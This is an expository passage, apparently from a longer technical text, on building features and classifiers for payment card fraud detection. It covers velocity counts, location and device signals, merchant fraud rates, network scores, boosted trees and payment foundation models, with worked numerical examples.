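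The von Mises curve handles times on either side of midnight, but its single peak does not suit a customer with two regular shopping times. Someone who pays for lunch at 12:30 and for groceries at 20:30 has a mean time of 16:30, when they may never shop.

Adding the periodic features to all the others raised savings by 13%, according to the paper's text. A chart caption gives 16.4%, which may be a copying error because it matches the figure for the combined filters. Like the combined filters, the periodic features helped little when added to the raw features alone. *Fraud Analytics*, a later research agenda for the field, lists von Mises features among its popular examples of feature engineering.

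### One card worked through

Suppose a card has made 12 purchases in the last 30 days, averaging €38 and totalling €456. The latest was €30 at 09:00 today. Starting at 21:00, a thief uses the card's details to make five payments in 20 minutes. The table gives the count and sum that a bank would compute just before each of these payments.

| Time | Amount | Since last payment | Last hour | Last 24 hours | Last 30 days | Amount ÷ 30-day mean |
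|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21:00 | €1 | 12 hours | 0, €0 | 1, €30 | 12, €456 | 0.03 |
| 21:04 | €2 | 4 minutes | 1, €1 | 2, €31 | 13, €457 | 0.06 |
| 21:09 | €5 | 5 minutes | 2, €3 | 3, €33 | 14, €459 | 0.15 |
| 21:15 | €60 | 6 minutes | 3, €8 | 4, €38 | 15, €464 | 1.9 |
| 21:20 | €420 | 5 minutes | 4, €68 | 5, €98 | 16, €524 | 12.8 |

The first payment stands out from the card's recent activity only by its tiny amount. The €60 payment is less than twice the mean, so its size is not unusual, but it is the fourth in 15 minutes. The €420 payment is extreme in both amount and frequency. A rule that declined any payment with three or more others in the previous hour would stop the last two and save €480 of the €488.

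The one-hour count is strong evidence of fraud because the card is used so little. Twelve purchases in 30 days averages one every 60 hours. If they came at random and independently, the chance of four in any given hour would be about three in a billion. The true chance is far higher because real purchases cluster, as when people buy several things on one trip. A classifier learns how much higher from past payments.

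The 30-day figures serve as a baseline. The count rises only from 12 to 16, so it would not reveal the burst on its own, but it shows that four payments in an hour are unusual. The thief's own payments also enter the baseline. The three small ones and the €60 payment pull the mean from €38 down to €32.75, which makes the €420 payment look slightly more extreme than it is. Several large payments would push the mean up and make the next one look more normal. The instructions for the language model in *SR-Fraud* (2026), a payment fraud detection system, include a warning that a compromised account or a burst of card testing can leave a history that looks deceptively consistent.

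### Card testing as a pattern

The five payments follow the usual order of card testing, from small amounts to a large one. *Development of New Methods for Detection and Control of Credit Card Fraud* (2025) argues that the whole attack is easier to detect than any single payment in it, because the intervals, amounts and merchant categories form a pattern.

Window totals capture only part of this pattern. Before the final payment, the one-hour sum is €68 from four payments, and it would be the same if the €60 payment had come first. Lucas and colleagues list this loss of order as a weakness of aggregated features and give the example of small test payments followed by one that empties the account. Adding the previous amount, or the smallest and largest amounts in the window, recovers some of the order. Some classifiers learn the order directly from the sequence of payments.

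Weighting errors by the money involved can make the problem worse. If a missed €1 fraud counts as a €1 error in training, missed test payments have almost no effect on what the classifier learns. Wickramanayake and colleagues describe an alternative that weights each missed fraud by the card's remaining credit limit. A missed €1 test on a card with €3,000 left then counts as a €3,000 error, which is closer to what the thief can take. A bank can do this, but a merchant cannot because it doesn't know the limit.

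Declined attempts matter too, because a bank that counts only successful payments will record a velocity of zero for a thief who guesses the security code wrongly six times before succeeding. When a thief tests hundreds of cards once each, no single card shows a burst, so the bank or merchant has to count attempts by device or merchant instead.

### Choosing the window

According to Lucas and Jurgovsky, there is no consensus on the best time windows, and researchers usually follow rules of thumb such as a day, a week or a month. Very short windows suit bursts of payments. *SR-Fraud* counts payments in the last 10 and 30 minutes and adds the shortest and median gaps between them. The choice of window matters even at this scale. Before the €420 payment in the example, the 30-minute count is 4 but the 10-minute count is 1, because the €5 payment was 11 minutes earlier.

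Lucas and colleagues also criticise fixed windows because they capture different amounts of activity for different customers. If the example card's normal purchases came at random, about two-thirds of them would have no other payment in the preceding 24 hours, so a daily total would usually be empty. Someone who pays for everything by card might make eight payments in the same period. One response is to summarise the last five or ten payments, however long they took.

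Most systems compute features over several time windows, as *RGH-GNN* (2026) does with counts and sums for each account. The classifier can then compare a burst of activity in the last hour with a normal month. Using several windows requires more computation and produces many nearly identical columns. Writing the features by hand also takes time. Tran cites a team that generated features automatically and reported 54% fewer false positives than with its previous approach.

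### Cards without a history

A new card has no purchase history to compare with. Much more commonly, a merchant has no history for a card because it is seeing that card for the first time. Wickramanayake and colleagues note that a merchant or payment gateway sees only the purchases that pass through it. A bank sees more, but not the purchases the same person makes with another bank's card.

Lucas and colleagues excluded test payments unless both the card and the terminal had at least two earlier ones, because their method needed sequences of three. This removed about a sixth of both the online payments and the online frauds. It also removed about a fifth of the face-to-face payments, but more than half of the face-to-face frauds (1,459 of 2,764). The fraud rate among the excluded face-to-face payments was roughly four times that of the rest. Testing a classifier only on payments with enough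 history would therefore overstate its performance.

The simplest treatment is to fill the gaps with zeros. Lucas and colleagues compared this with two ways of combining 16 forests, each trained for a different length of history. Zeros did at least as well, with a PR-AUC of 0.320 online, against 0.317 for the better combination. Their missing values were scores from a sequence model, so the finding may not carry over to counts and averages, where a zero is ambiguous. A 24-hour sum of €0 could belong to a card issued yesterday or to a ten-year-old card that is seldom used, so it helps to add the card's age or its total number of payments as a feature.

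Averages need more care, because one purchase makes a poor baseline. If a new customer's first payment is €10, a second payment of €60 is six times the mean. A common statistical remedy is to blend the card's mean with the mean for similar cards:

m′ = (n·m + k·m₀) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of payments on the card, m is their mean, m₀ is the mean for the group, and k sets how much weight the group mean gets. With a group mean of €45 and k = 5, the new card's baseline is about €39, and the €60 payment is only 1.5 times that baseline. As the card builds up its own history, the group mean affects the baseline less.

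### Keeping the counts up to date

In the worked example, the features change every few minutes. If the bank refreshed them only overnight, the one-hour count would be useless because every payment in the burst would look like the card's first that evening. The comparison with the 30-day mean would remain much more useful, since €420 is 11 times the old mean of €38. A bank can therefore compute long-term averages overnight, but has to update velocity features, such as the one-hour count, with each payment.

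Systems keep velocity features current by storing partial totals. For example, they can store a one-hour count as 60 one-minute counts. When a payment arrives, the system adds it to the current minute's count and discards counts more than an hour old. If it also stores each minute's sum of amounts and sum of squared amounts, it can calculate the mean and standard deviation for any window without rereading the original payments.

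A count that fades with time uses even fewer computing resources. The system stores one number and the time of its last update. At each payment it multiplies the number by exp(−Δt/τ), where Δt is the time since the last update and τ is a chosen constant, and then adds 1. With τ set to one hour, the example card's fading count just before the €420 payment is 3.2, compared with an exact count of 4. Each payment's contribution to this approximate count shrinks gradually instead of disappearing at the end of the hour.

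Correa Bahnsen and colleagues warn that recalculating too many features for each payment may make a system too slow to decide. Wickramanayake and colleagues describe a design in which, as in Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' system, only simple rules run before approval. The model with richer features runs afterwards and takes more than a minute. The payments in the example were four to six minutes apart, so even the slow model could have blocked the card before the €420 payment if it had flagged an earlier one.

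When payments arrive almost together, each may be scored before the others enter the count, so a script that submits ten payments in one second can make all ten look like the first. The training data should reproduce this delay. If developers compute the training features from a complete database, the classifier learns to rely on counts that will not be available when it scores a live payment.

### Legitimate bursts

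Genuine customers also make bursts of payments. Someone buying presents in December may make five payments in an hour, and the one-hour count just before the fifth is 4, the same as for the thief. Wickramanayake and colleagues mention travel and sudden illness as other events that make genuine payments look wrong.

The precision of alerts based only on purchase count depends on how common fraudulent and legitimate bursts of purchases are. Suppose that in an ordinary week one card in 1,000 shows a fraudulent burst and two in 1,000 show a similar burst from normal shopping. One in three alerts would then be correct. If legitimate bursts become ten times as common before Christmas, precision falls to one in 21, or about 5%, even though the rule and the rate of fraudulent bursts have not changed.

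Combining features recovers much of the lost precision. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of the fraudulent bursts but only 2% of the legitimate ones include a payment more than ten times the card's mean. Requiring both signs would raise precision before Christmas to 60%, but would miss 40% of the fraudulent bursts. This is why a classifier that can combine a count with a deviation is more useful than a limit on either alone.

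Lucas and Jurgovsky describe a study that added public holidays and outside information about countries as features, and its results suggest that the classifier performed better on new data. Features can also compare a card with other cards on the same day, so that four payments in an hour are weaker evidence of fraud when many customers are doing the same.

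## Features built from location, device and merchant

A single fraudulent purchase of an ordinary amount barely changes a card's transaction counts and averages. To detect it, a classifier needs the payment's location, device or merchant. These are recorded as names, which the bank must first convert into numbers.

### From places to distances and speeds

If a bank knows the latitude φ and longitude λ of two shops, it can compute the distance between them over the Earth's surface:

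d = 2R · arcsin √( sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²(Δλ/2) )

Here Δφ and Δλ are the differences in latitude and longitude, and R is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km. One useful feature is the distance from a payment to the nearest place where the card is often used. This works better than the distance to the card's average position. Someone who divides the week evenly between Madrid and Barcelona has an average position in rural Aragon, about 250 km from both, but the distance to the nearest usual place is close to zero in either city.

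Dividing the distance between two consecutive payments on a card by the time between them gives the implied travel speed. Suppose a shop in Madrid takes a card at 12:00 and a shop in Paris takes the same card at 12:45. The cities are about 1,050 km apart, so the implied speed is 1,050 / 0.75 = 1,400 km/h. An airliner cruises at about 900 km/h, so one person cannot have made both payments. Lucas and Jurgovsky call such pairs "collisions".

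Checking the travel speed implied by two payments works in shops because a physical card can be in only one place. An impossible speed means that someone has copied the card, the record is wrong, or a family has loaded one card onto two phones. The test does not show which payment is fraudulent. If a thief pays in Madrid and the customer then pays in Paris, the alert flags the customer's genuine payment.

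A check on travel speed between purchases misses a thief who stays near the victim. If a wallet is stolen in a café and a card from it is used next door ten minutes later, the calculated speed is almost zero. *A data mining approach using transaction patterns for card fraud detection* (2013) points out that criminals can use a cloned or lost card close to the owner's normal area, and that people differ too much for one fixed distance limit to suit everyone.

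Small errors can also produce large speeds. Two shops 800 metres apart and 20 seconds apart imply 144 km/h, so a bank needs a minimum distance or time gap. Some data, such as the records Lucas and Jurgovsky describe, give only the merchant's country. If the bank measured from capital to capital, a trip of about 40 km from Luxembourg City to Trier, in Germany, would count as roughly 600 km.

### First use in a country

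A bank that knows only the country of a payment can still flag the card's first payment there. *APATE* (Van Vlasselaer, Bravo and colleagues, 2015) tested such flags on about 3.3 million online payments from a large Belgian card issuer, using payment history from the past hour, day or week.

The one-week flag was on for 72% of payments, mostly because the card had not been used at all in the previous week, which was the case for 52% of payments. Another 20% or so came from cards used that week only in other countries. A first-use flag therefore needs a long payment history, and the team had only a few weeks of data.

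The merchant's region was strongly related to fraud:

| Merchant's region | Share of payments | Fraud rate |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 16.1% | 0.05% |
| Rest of the EU | 75.4% | 0.45% |
| Rest of the world | 8.5% | 5.36% |

In the paper's data, merchants outside the EU took 8.5% of the payments and 57% of the frauds. Declining all of those payments would block about 18 genuine ones for every fraud stopped. The rates are approximate because the paper gives an overall fraud rate of 0.78% in one place and 48,000 frauds, about 1.5% of payments, in another.

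Van Vlasselaer and colleagues raised a random forest's ROC-AUC only from 0.953 to 0.955 when they added country, currency and average-amount features to purchase history. This result does not isolate the effect of location, because they added the three kinds of feature together and the purchase-history features already included counts and amounts per country. Gains that matter to investigators can also fail to show up in ROC-AUC. The researchers suggest that Europe's shared currency and short distances make country less informative there than it might be in North America or Australia. They did not test distance or speed.

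How the country is encoded may also affect detection. If each country has its own yes-or-no column, the classifier has to learn about each one from scratch. Lucas and Jurgovsky describe two alternatives. One places countries on a similarity map learned from a public knowledge base, and the other replaces the country's name with statistics such as population, economic output and a corruption index. Both improved detection by a similar amount.

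### Why location is weaker online

An online order has no single location. It has several, and they can disagree for innocent reasons.

| Field | What it suggests | An innocent mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | Where the customer's connection joins the internet | A virtual private network (VPN), a work network or a roaming phone |
| Billing address | Where the cardholder lives | A recent move |
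| Delivery address | Where the goods go | A gift, an office or a holiday flat |
| Merchant's country | Where the business is registered | A foreign shop or streaming service |

The merchant's country is an especially poor guide to where the customer is. In the Belgian data, three-quarters of online payments went to merchants elsewhere in the EU, and cardholders could make them from home. A travel speed computed from merchants' countries would therefore be meaningless. One computed from IP addresses is better, but a customer in Brussels who connects to a VPN server in New York appears to travel 5,900 km in two minutes. A fraudster can also use a VPN to appear close to the victim.

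An issuer may receive only some of these fields. Someone who submitted a question to the European Banking Authority complained that this keeps some payment providers from using a risk-based exemption in the same way as others.

### Travellers, migrants and VPN users

Much of the harm from location features falls on legitimate customers who look out of place. A traveller uses a card far from home. A migrant may have a new card with little history, shop from merchants in their home country and send goods to relatives there. A VPN user may appear to be in a different city every day. Tax and colleagues argue that fraud teams should check their decisions for fairness, because false alarms cancel real people's purchases and disable their accounts.

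An overall false-positive rate can hide this burden. Van Vlasselaer and colleagues set their random forest's threshold to flag 1% of genuine payments, and it caught 87% of the frauds. They did not break down the false alarms by region. In the worst case, with all of them outside the EU, the forest would have flagged about 12% of the genuine payments there.

There seems to be no independently measured false-decline rate for foreign payments. The available figures are approval rates, which mix fraud checks with other causes:

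- Antom's *Failed Payments* reports that issuers approve under 60% of cross-border card payments in its data, against more than 90% for local methods such as Brazil's Pix. Antom is a payments company, and the two groups differ in more than the border.
- PYMNTS, a payments research and news company, surveyed 300 heads of payments or fraud at international online retailers. It found that 70% of US firms had more failed payments in cross-border sales than in domestic ones.
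- Visa's *Improving the credit authorization customer experience* gives decline rates of 3 in 100 for face-to-face payments and 2 in 10 for online ones in certain Latin American countries. These cover all declines, whatever the reason.

Suspected fraud is only the second most common reason for declines worldwide, according to Visa's *Helping to maximize merchant success through authorization and fraud prevention* (2025). Approval rates exclude orders that the merchant's own system refuses. In an example from Stripe's *Acceptance analytics*, issuers approve 94.9% of the payments that reach them, a rate that excludes 1,000 payments blocked earlier.

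The Paypers' *To be domestic or not to be domestic* defines a cross-border payment as one where the cardholder's bank and the merchant's bank are in different countries. A Belgian at home who orders from an Irish shop therefore makes a cross-border payment, while a Spaniard in Tokyo who orders from a Spanish shop makes a domestic one.

Step-up authentication, which asks the customer for further proof of identity, is a milder response than declining a payment. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) allows payment providers to skip strong customer authentication for some low-risk remote payments, but only if real-time analysis has found none of six warning signs. These include an abnormal location of the payer, a high-risk location of the payee and unusual information about the payer's device. A traveller may therefore face an extra check that a customer at home would not. A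 traveller who has removed their home SIM card may also be unable to receive a code sent by text message.

Other people's payments can make a traveller look less suspicious. In Tran's example, a husband's first payment on a trip abroad may raise an alert, but a payment by his wife from the same city makes both payments more believable.

### Devices and sessions

A merchant or banking app can recognise a returning device by a stored identifier, or by a combination of details such as the browser, screen size and language. The basic feature is whether the account has used this device before. A new device alone is weak evidence of fraud, because people buy new phones and clear their browsers. Suppose that 90% of frauds and 5% of genuine payments come from a new device, and that 0.2% of payments are fraud. A payment from a new device would then have a 3.5% chance of being fraud. If 80% of the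 frauds from new devices and 10% of the genuine payments from new devices also involve a new delivery address, a payment with both signs would have a 22% chance of being fraud.

The flag also fails in scams and in some account takeovers, where the payment comes from the customer's own device.

Counts and sums can also be calculated per device instead of per card, which helps detect card testing. *GPT-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search for Symbolic Regression in Financial Fraud Detection* (2024) describes counts and sums for fields that include the device, IP address and shipping e-mail address, over 11 windows from 15 minutes to 90 days. A family might use three cards on one computer in 90 days, while a card tester might try 40 in 15 minutes. IP addresses need higher limits, since a university or a mobile network can put thousands of customers behind one address.

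Session signals describe how the customer behaved before paying: how long they browsed, whether they pasted the card number, and how long they held each key while typing. The argument for using typing rhythm is that a thief can steal a password more easily than imitate how its owner types. But Yousefi, Alaghband and Garibay (2019), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Machine Learning Techniques and User Authentication Approaches*, found too few studies of such signals in fraud detection and reviewed work on user authentication instead. Authentication checks whether the same person is at the keyboard, usually by comparing their typing with earlier samples, which a shop doesn't have for a first-time customer.

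Fraudsters can fake browsing more easily than typing. Wickramanayake and colleagues describe fraudsters who imitate genuine shoppers by adding a few items to the basket and removing them before buying something expensive.

### The merchant's past fraud rate

Some merchants attract more fraud because their goods are easy to resell, their checks are weak or criminals have compromised their terminals. A bank can measure this as the share of a merchant's recent payments that were fraudulent. Unlike a count or sum of payments, this feature depends on fraud labels, which arrive late.

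The *Fraud Detection Handbook* computes each terminal's fraud rate over windows of 1, 7 and 30 days. Each window ends seven days back because the handbook assumes that the bank learns a payment's true status after a week. The handbook's *Baseline fraud detection system* calls this assumption simplistic. Some chargebacks take months, so even the shifted windows will count some frauds as genuine.

Because of the delay, a terminal's risk score responds late both when fraud starts and when it stops. In the Handbook's simulated data, a compromised terminal's score stays at its old level for about the first week, then rises sharply. It remains high for at least another week after the attack ends, which penalises genuine customers. The simulation also makes the feature look more effective than it would be in practice, because real terminals seldom switch from almost no fraud to only fraudulent transactions.

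A small shop with one fraud in four payments has a fraud rate of 25%, but that is mostly chance. A bank can correct for this by blending the shop's rate with the rate for its merchant category, using the same method as for a new card's average. If the category's rate is 0.5% and counts for as much as 100 payments, the small shop's estimated rate falls to 1.4%. A large shop with 50 frauds in 2,000 payments gets 2.4%, so it ranks as riskier.

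*Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) describes a card fraud model that uses smoothed fraud rates for both the merchant and its category, so it can estimate an unfamiliar merchant's risk from similar businesses. The paper also warns that a high-risk merchant may later become harmless.

The merchant fraud rate computed for each training payment must exclude that payment's own label. Otherwise, a merchant with only one payment has a rate of either 0% or 100%, which reveals the label. The classifier then relies too heavily on this feature and performs poorly on new payments.

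Merchant features that use no fraud labels seem to help less. In a doctoral thesis, Jurgovsky found that aggregates from cardholders' histories were more useful than those from merchants' histories. In Van Vlasselaer and colleagues' random forest, however, the two most important features were the average amount spent at the merchant over the past week and a merchant feature derived from a network of past frauds.

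### Spreading fraud labels through a network

A merchant's fraud rate uses only its own payments. A network can also use the histories of its customers, and of the other merchants where they shop. Van Vlasselaer and colleagues made each card, merchant and payment a point, or node, and joined each payment to its card and its merchant. They then let suspicion flow outward from confirmed frauds by repeating this calculation until the scores settled:

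s_new = 0.85 · Q · s_old + 0.15 · z

Here s holds one suspicion score per node. Q divides each node's score among its neighbours according to the strength of the links, and z adds a fixed amount to the scores of the known frauds at every step. The method is a form of personalised PageRank, adapted from an algorithm for ranking web pages.

Suppose a thief uses card A at a shop, and card B makes a genuine purchase at the same shop. If all the links are equally strong, the fraudulent payment ends up with a score of 0.39, the shop 0.23, card A 0.16, the genuine purchase 0.15 and card B 0.06. Card B's owner has done nothing wrong, but the card's score is still useful if the shop has leaked its customers' card details. A card with no connection to the shop or its customers scores zero.

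The team multiplied the weights of links and frauds by e^(−γh), where h is the time elapsed, so older ones count for less. Three values of γ produce short-, medium- and long-term scores. The paper gives different time units for the three, but the weights fade as it describes only if h is always in minutes. A link then loses half its weight in about 23 minutes, 3 hours or 5 days, depending on γ.

The system recomputed the scores every midnight. When a card paid a merchant for the first time during the day, the system gave the payment a share of each one's score. A card or merchant absent from the network got a score of zero, the same as one with a clean record.

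With only the nine network features, the random forest reached a ROC-AUC of 0.920. Purchase history alone gave 0.953, and all the features together gave 0.986. The full model still reached 0.971 on payments where the card had not been used in the previous hour, which include the first fraud in a burst.

Van Belle, Baesens and De Weerdt (2022), in *CATCHM*, compared this approach with features that an algorithm learns from the network. The algorithm takes many random walks between nodes and gives each node 128 coordinates, so that nodes that often appear close together on the walks get similar coordinates. They also added an artificial node connected to every known fraud. Walks can pass through it from one fraud to another, which gives the frauds more similar coordinates. A new payment takes its coordinates from earlier payments on the same card or, if there are none, at the same merchant.

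The test used 3.2 million real card payments from 2013, of which 0.32% were fraud. Each model trained on four days and scored the next, and the team repeated this ten times.

| Features | Mean PR-AUC |
|---|---|
| Raw features | 0.15 |
| Purchase history | 0.35 |
| Purchase history and PageRank scores | 0.42 |
| Purchase history and learned coordinates | 0.57 |

The learned coordinates reached 0.50 without the artificial node, so the fraud labels in the network accounted for part of the gain. Results varied by about 0.1 between repetitions, which makes the PageRank gain less certain than the larger gain. Payment foundation models, which are large models trained on payment histories, can also learn from such links.

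*TitAnt* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) supports the same conclusion, although it studies Alipay transfers, which are payments between users and involve no card or merchant. Adding learned network coordinates to 52 hand-made features raised the F1 score on all seven test days, by between 1.4 and 5.9 percentage points. About 70% of the fraudsters had committed fraud more than once, so a network could connect their victims. Unlike in *CATCHM*, coordinates learned with fraud labels did slightly worse than those learned without them, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the rarity of fraud.

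Very popular merchants weaken these methods because they connect almost everyone. One fraud at a national supermarket chain puts a little suspicion on a huge number of customers. Van Belle and colleagues cite later versions of the PageRank method that treat these merchants differently, and others that use investigators' findings.

Label delay is a more serious problem for the published results. In the *CATCHM* test, the training days ran up to the test day, leaving no gap for customers to report fraud. A bank scoring Friday's payments would not know about most of Thursday's frauds, so its network would have fewer known frauds to spread suspicion from. The gain from 0.35 to 0.57 is probably larger than a bank would see in use.

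## Classifiers, from tree models to payment foundation models

Fraud teams have long used logistic regression and decision trees to turn these features into a score. In 2025 and 2026, several payment companies published much larger models that work directly on the payment history.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and squeezes the total into a value between 0 and 1:

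z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training chooses the weights that make the known labels as likely as possible. Suppose, with invented weights, that z starts at −7, each other payment in the last hour adds 0.9, and the ratio of the amount to the card's 30-day mean adds 0.25 per unit. The card from the earlier example then gets these scores:

| Payment | Others in the last hour | Amount ÷ mean | z | Score |
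|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary purchase | 0 | 1 | −6.75 | 0.1% |
| The thief's €60 payment | 3 | 1.9 | −3.8 | 2.1% |
| The thief's €420 payment | 4 | 12.8 | −0.2 | 45% |
| A single large purchase by the owner | 0 | 12.8 | −3.8 | 2.2% |

The total z is the logarithm of the odds of fraud, so each extra payment in the hour multiplies the odds by about 2.5, whatever the amount. Without a feature for the combination, logistic regression cannot score a large amount during a burst of payments higher than the sum of the two signs. It also assumes that the fourth payment in an hour adds as much to z as the first.

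A common remedy for the second problem is to divide each feature into ranges and give each range its own weight. Cao and colleagues found that this greatly improved logistic regression on their Alipay transfers, where up to 200 ranges per feature worked best.

### Decision trees, random forests and boosting

A decision tree sorts payments through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as "at least three other payments in the last hour?" followed by "more than ten times the card's mean?". Each payment ends in one group, or leaf, and its score is the share of training payments in that leaf that were fraudulent.

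The training algorithm tries many possible tests and keeps the one that best separates fraud from legitimate payments. Separation is often measured by Gini impurity, 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of fraud in a group. It is zero when a group is all fraud or all legitimate. In the invented ordinary week from before, 60% of the 100 fraudulent bursts and 2% of the 200 legitimate ones include a payment above ten times the mean. Testing for such a payment gives one leaf with 60 fraudulent and 4 legitimate bursts, and another with 40 and 196. The average impurity falls from 0.44 to 0.25, and the leaves' scores, which are their shares of fraud, are 94% and 17%.

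A single deep tree fits chance patterns in its training data. A random forest reduces this overfitting by growing hundreds of trees and averaging their scores, so that the mistakes of individual trees partly cancel out. Each tree is trained on a random sample of the payments and considers a random subset of the features at each split.

Gradient boosting builds its trees one after another. It starts by giving every payment the same score, the overall fraud rate. It then computes the error yᵢ − pᵢ for each payment, where yᵢ is 1 for fraud and pᵢ is the current score, fits a small tree to those errors, and adds a fraction of the tree's output to the score:

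Fₘ(x) = Fₘ₋₁(x) + η · hₘ(x)

F is the log-odds of fraud, hₘ is the new tree and η is a small step size, such as 0.1. With 0.2% fraud, F starts at −6.2. If the trees that test the one-hour count add 2.5 for the thief's last payment, and those that combine count and amount add 3, F reaches −0.7 and the score is 33%. Each new tree mainly corrects the scores of payments that earlier trees scored badly. With too many trees, the model starts to fit noise. In the Alipay data, F1 rose up to 400 trees and was lower at 800.

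Cao and colleagues ran several methods on the same 52 features for seven consecutive days in April 2017:

| Method | Mean F1 over seven days |
|---|---|
| Isolation forest, which looks for unusual payments without using labels | 11% |
| ID3, a single decision tree | 43% |
| C5.0, an improved single tree | 50% |
| Logistic regression on binned features | 57% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 62% |

Boosted trees won on every day. The weak result for the isolation forest is a useful warning, because most unusual payments are not fraud.

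Boosted trees suit fraud data because they split on thresholds, so it makes no difference whether an amount is in euros or on a logarithmic scale. They also find combinations of features without anyone specifying them. Hand-made features already summarise the card's history, so a more complex model can add little using the same columns, as Uddin found when combining XGBoost with a neural network. A new method adds little unless it beats a well-tuned boosted tree trained on good aggregated features.

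### Training on rare fraud

Weighting the classes is one way to handle the rarity of fraud. A common formula gives each class a weight of N / (2N_c), where N is the number of payments and N_c the number in the class. With 200 frauds among 100,000 payments, each fraud counts 250 times and each legitimate payment about 0.5 times, so the two classes have equal total weight in training.

Undersampling has a similar effect. The developer keeps every fraud but only a share β of the legitimate payments, which also makes training faster. Lucas and Jurgovsky point out that at extreme imbalance, undersampling discards so much data that performance can suffer. Balancing the bank's data completely would discard 99,600 of its 99,800 legitimate payments. Methods such as EasyEnsemble and UnderBagging recover some of the loss by training many classifiers, each on a different sample of the legitimate payments,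 and combining them.

Either method inflates the scores. Among payments that look alike, undersampling leaves the number of frauds unchanged but shrinks the number of legitimate payments to β of what it was, so the odds of fraud grow by a factor of 1/β. Reversing this gives the true probability p from the score pₛ:

p = β·pₛ / (β·pₛ + 1 − pₛ)

If the bank balances its data completely, β is 0.002, and a score of 0.90 corresponds to a true fraud probability of 1.8%. Under the thresholds worked out earlier for the headphones order, the bank should challenge that customer, but it would decline them if it read the 0.90 as a probability. Fraud becomes as likely as not at a score of 0.998. A model trained with class weights needs the same correction, with β replaced by the ratio of the legitimate weight to the fraud weight. The correction does not change the order of the payments, so PR-AUC is the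 same with or without it.

Oversampling repeats existing frauds. Lucas and Jurgovsky note that the copies add no information, lengthen training and can make a classifier memorise individual frauds. SMOTE creates artificial frauds instead, but these can fall among normal purchases because the method ignores nearby legitimate payments. They also imitate past schemes, which is a drawback when fraud changes.

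### Models that process the payment sequence

Aggregated features lose the order of payments, and early attempts to recover it used hidden Markov models. These models assume that each payment comes from one of a few unobserved states, which might correspond to everyday shopping or an occasional big purchase. Each state has its own distribution of amounts and its own probabilities of being followed by each state. The model uses these to calculate how likely any sequence of amounts is.

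Lucas and colleagues trained eight such models on the Belgian card data described earlier, one for each combination of three choices: histories with or without fraud, grouped by card or by terminal, and recorded as amounts or as gaps between payments. For each new payment, they computed how well it and the two before it fitted each model, and gave those eight numbers to a random forest as extra features. A sequence is suspicious if it fits the models trained on fraudulent histories well and those trained on genuine ones badly.

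| PR-AUC of a random forest | Online | Online, with sequence features | In store | In store, with sequence features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw features | 0.212 | 0.298 | 0.082 | 0.152 |
| Adding four card totals | 0.343 | 0.375 | 0.144 | 0.170 |
| Adding four terminal totals as well | 0.383 | 0.397 | 0.167 | 0.177 |

The sequence features helped in every row, and proportionally more in stores, but their contribution shrank as the ordinary features improved, from 41% to 4% online and from 85% to 6% in stores. Online, the four simple terminal totals helped more than all eight Markov models (0.383 against 0.375). With AdaBoost and the full set of totals, the sequence features raised the online score only from 0.263 to 0.264.

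In 2018, Jurgovsky and several of the same researchers tested a neural network called a long short-term memory network (LSTM) on the Belgian data. An LSTM processes a card's payments one at a time and updates a list of numbers that serves as its memory, with learned rules for what to keep and what to discard. Training on fraud labels shapes both the memory and the final score. Lucas and colleagues report that the LSTM beat a random forest with aggregated features only in stores, and only slightly, and that the two models caught different frauds there. In a later survey, Lucas and Jurgovsky write that aggregated features did best overall in the same study, even in stores. In both accounts, the LSTM brought no advantage online. Lucas and Jurgovsky expected sequences to help more in stores, because people's purchases there follow more consistent patterns.

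Newer models use the Transformer, the neural network design behind large language models. For each payment, it combines the others in the history, weighting each by its learned relevance. The model can therefore use information directly from a payment made 40 purchases earlier, while an LSTM has to carry that information through every step in between. Yeh, Saini and colleagues (2025) compared the two designs at Visa in *TREASURE* by swapping the network inside an otherwise identical model. On Visa's in-house measure for detecting abnormal payments, the LSTM version beat Visa's existing system by 44%, and the Transformer version beat it by 112%.

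### Antom's 3-in-1 Transformer

A payment company has billions of past payments but few confirmed frauds. A payment foundation model first learns from the unlabelled payments, for example by predicting a customer's next purchase. Developers then adapt it to detect fraud using the labels they have, a step called fine-tuning.

Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer*, describe one of the largest, built at Ant International, the company that owns Antom. It has about 7 billion parameters, of which about 1.7 billion are active for any one task. It combines three kinds of input:

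- **Sequences.** Separate Transformers process the earlier payments of the user, the card and the device. Each payment enters as its amount, its categories and the time elapsed.
- **Tables.** Another network takes the raw features of the current payment and the company's hand-made statistics, and learns how they interact.
- **Graphs.** A third network represents each user through their account profile and their links to other users, much like the network features described earlier.

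A final stage combines the three, weighting them differently for different tasks. The graph part is too slow to run during a payment, so Ant computes its results in advance and looks them up.

The sequence Transformers learn by matching the older part of each customer's history with a statistical summary of what the customer did next. The graph network learns to produce similar outputs for the same user when some links are missing, and to reconstruct how many links of each kind the user has. This pretraining uses no fraud labels. Fine-tuning on labelled payments then adjusts the sequence Transformers and trains the table part and the final stage, while the graph network stays fixed.

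To test whether this knowledge transfers, the team fine-tuned the model for a business whose payments were not in its pretraining data. The fine-tuned model did 34.5% better than the same network trained from scratch on the same labels. The gain was still 34.2% after excluding a few accounts with a lot of fraud. Both figures are based on an anonymised business metric, so outsiders cannot tell whether they mean more fraud caught, less money lost or something else. ROC-AUC, the only named measure in this test, rose by 0.052.

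Pretraining also reduced the number of labels needed. The comparison below uses recall among the riskiest 0.5% of payments, the share on which Ant intervenes.

| Business | From scratch, all labels | Pretrained, some labels |
|---|---|---|
| A global online marketplace | 7.8% | 8.3% (25% of labels) |
| A pool of merchants in several industries | 8.1% | 10.2% (25% of labels) |
| AlipayHK | 10.4% | 27.8% (10% of labels) |

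For the marketplace, the gap is smaller than the 1 to 2 percentage point variation between repeated runs, so the pretrained model roughly matched the other one with a quarter of the labels. AlipayHK is a much clearer case. Its training data held only 732 frauds, of which the 10% label sample included 76. Its customers also averaged 126 earlier payments, which gave the pretrained model much more history to use.

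### TRIDENT-Seq and the online trial

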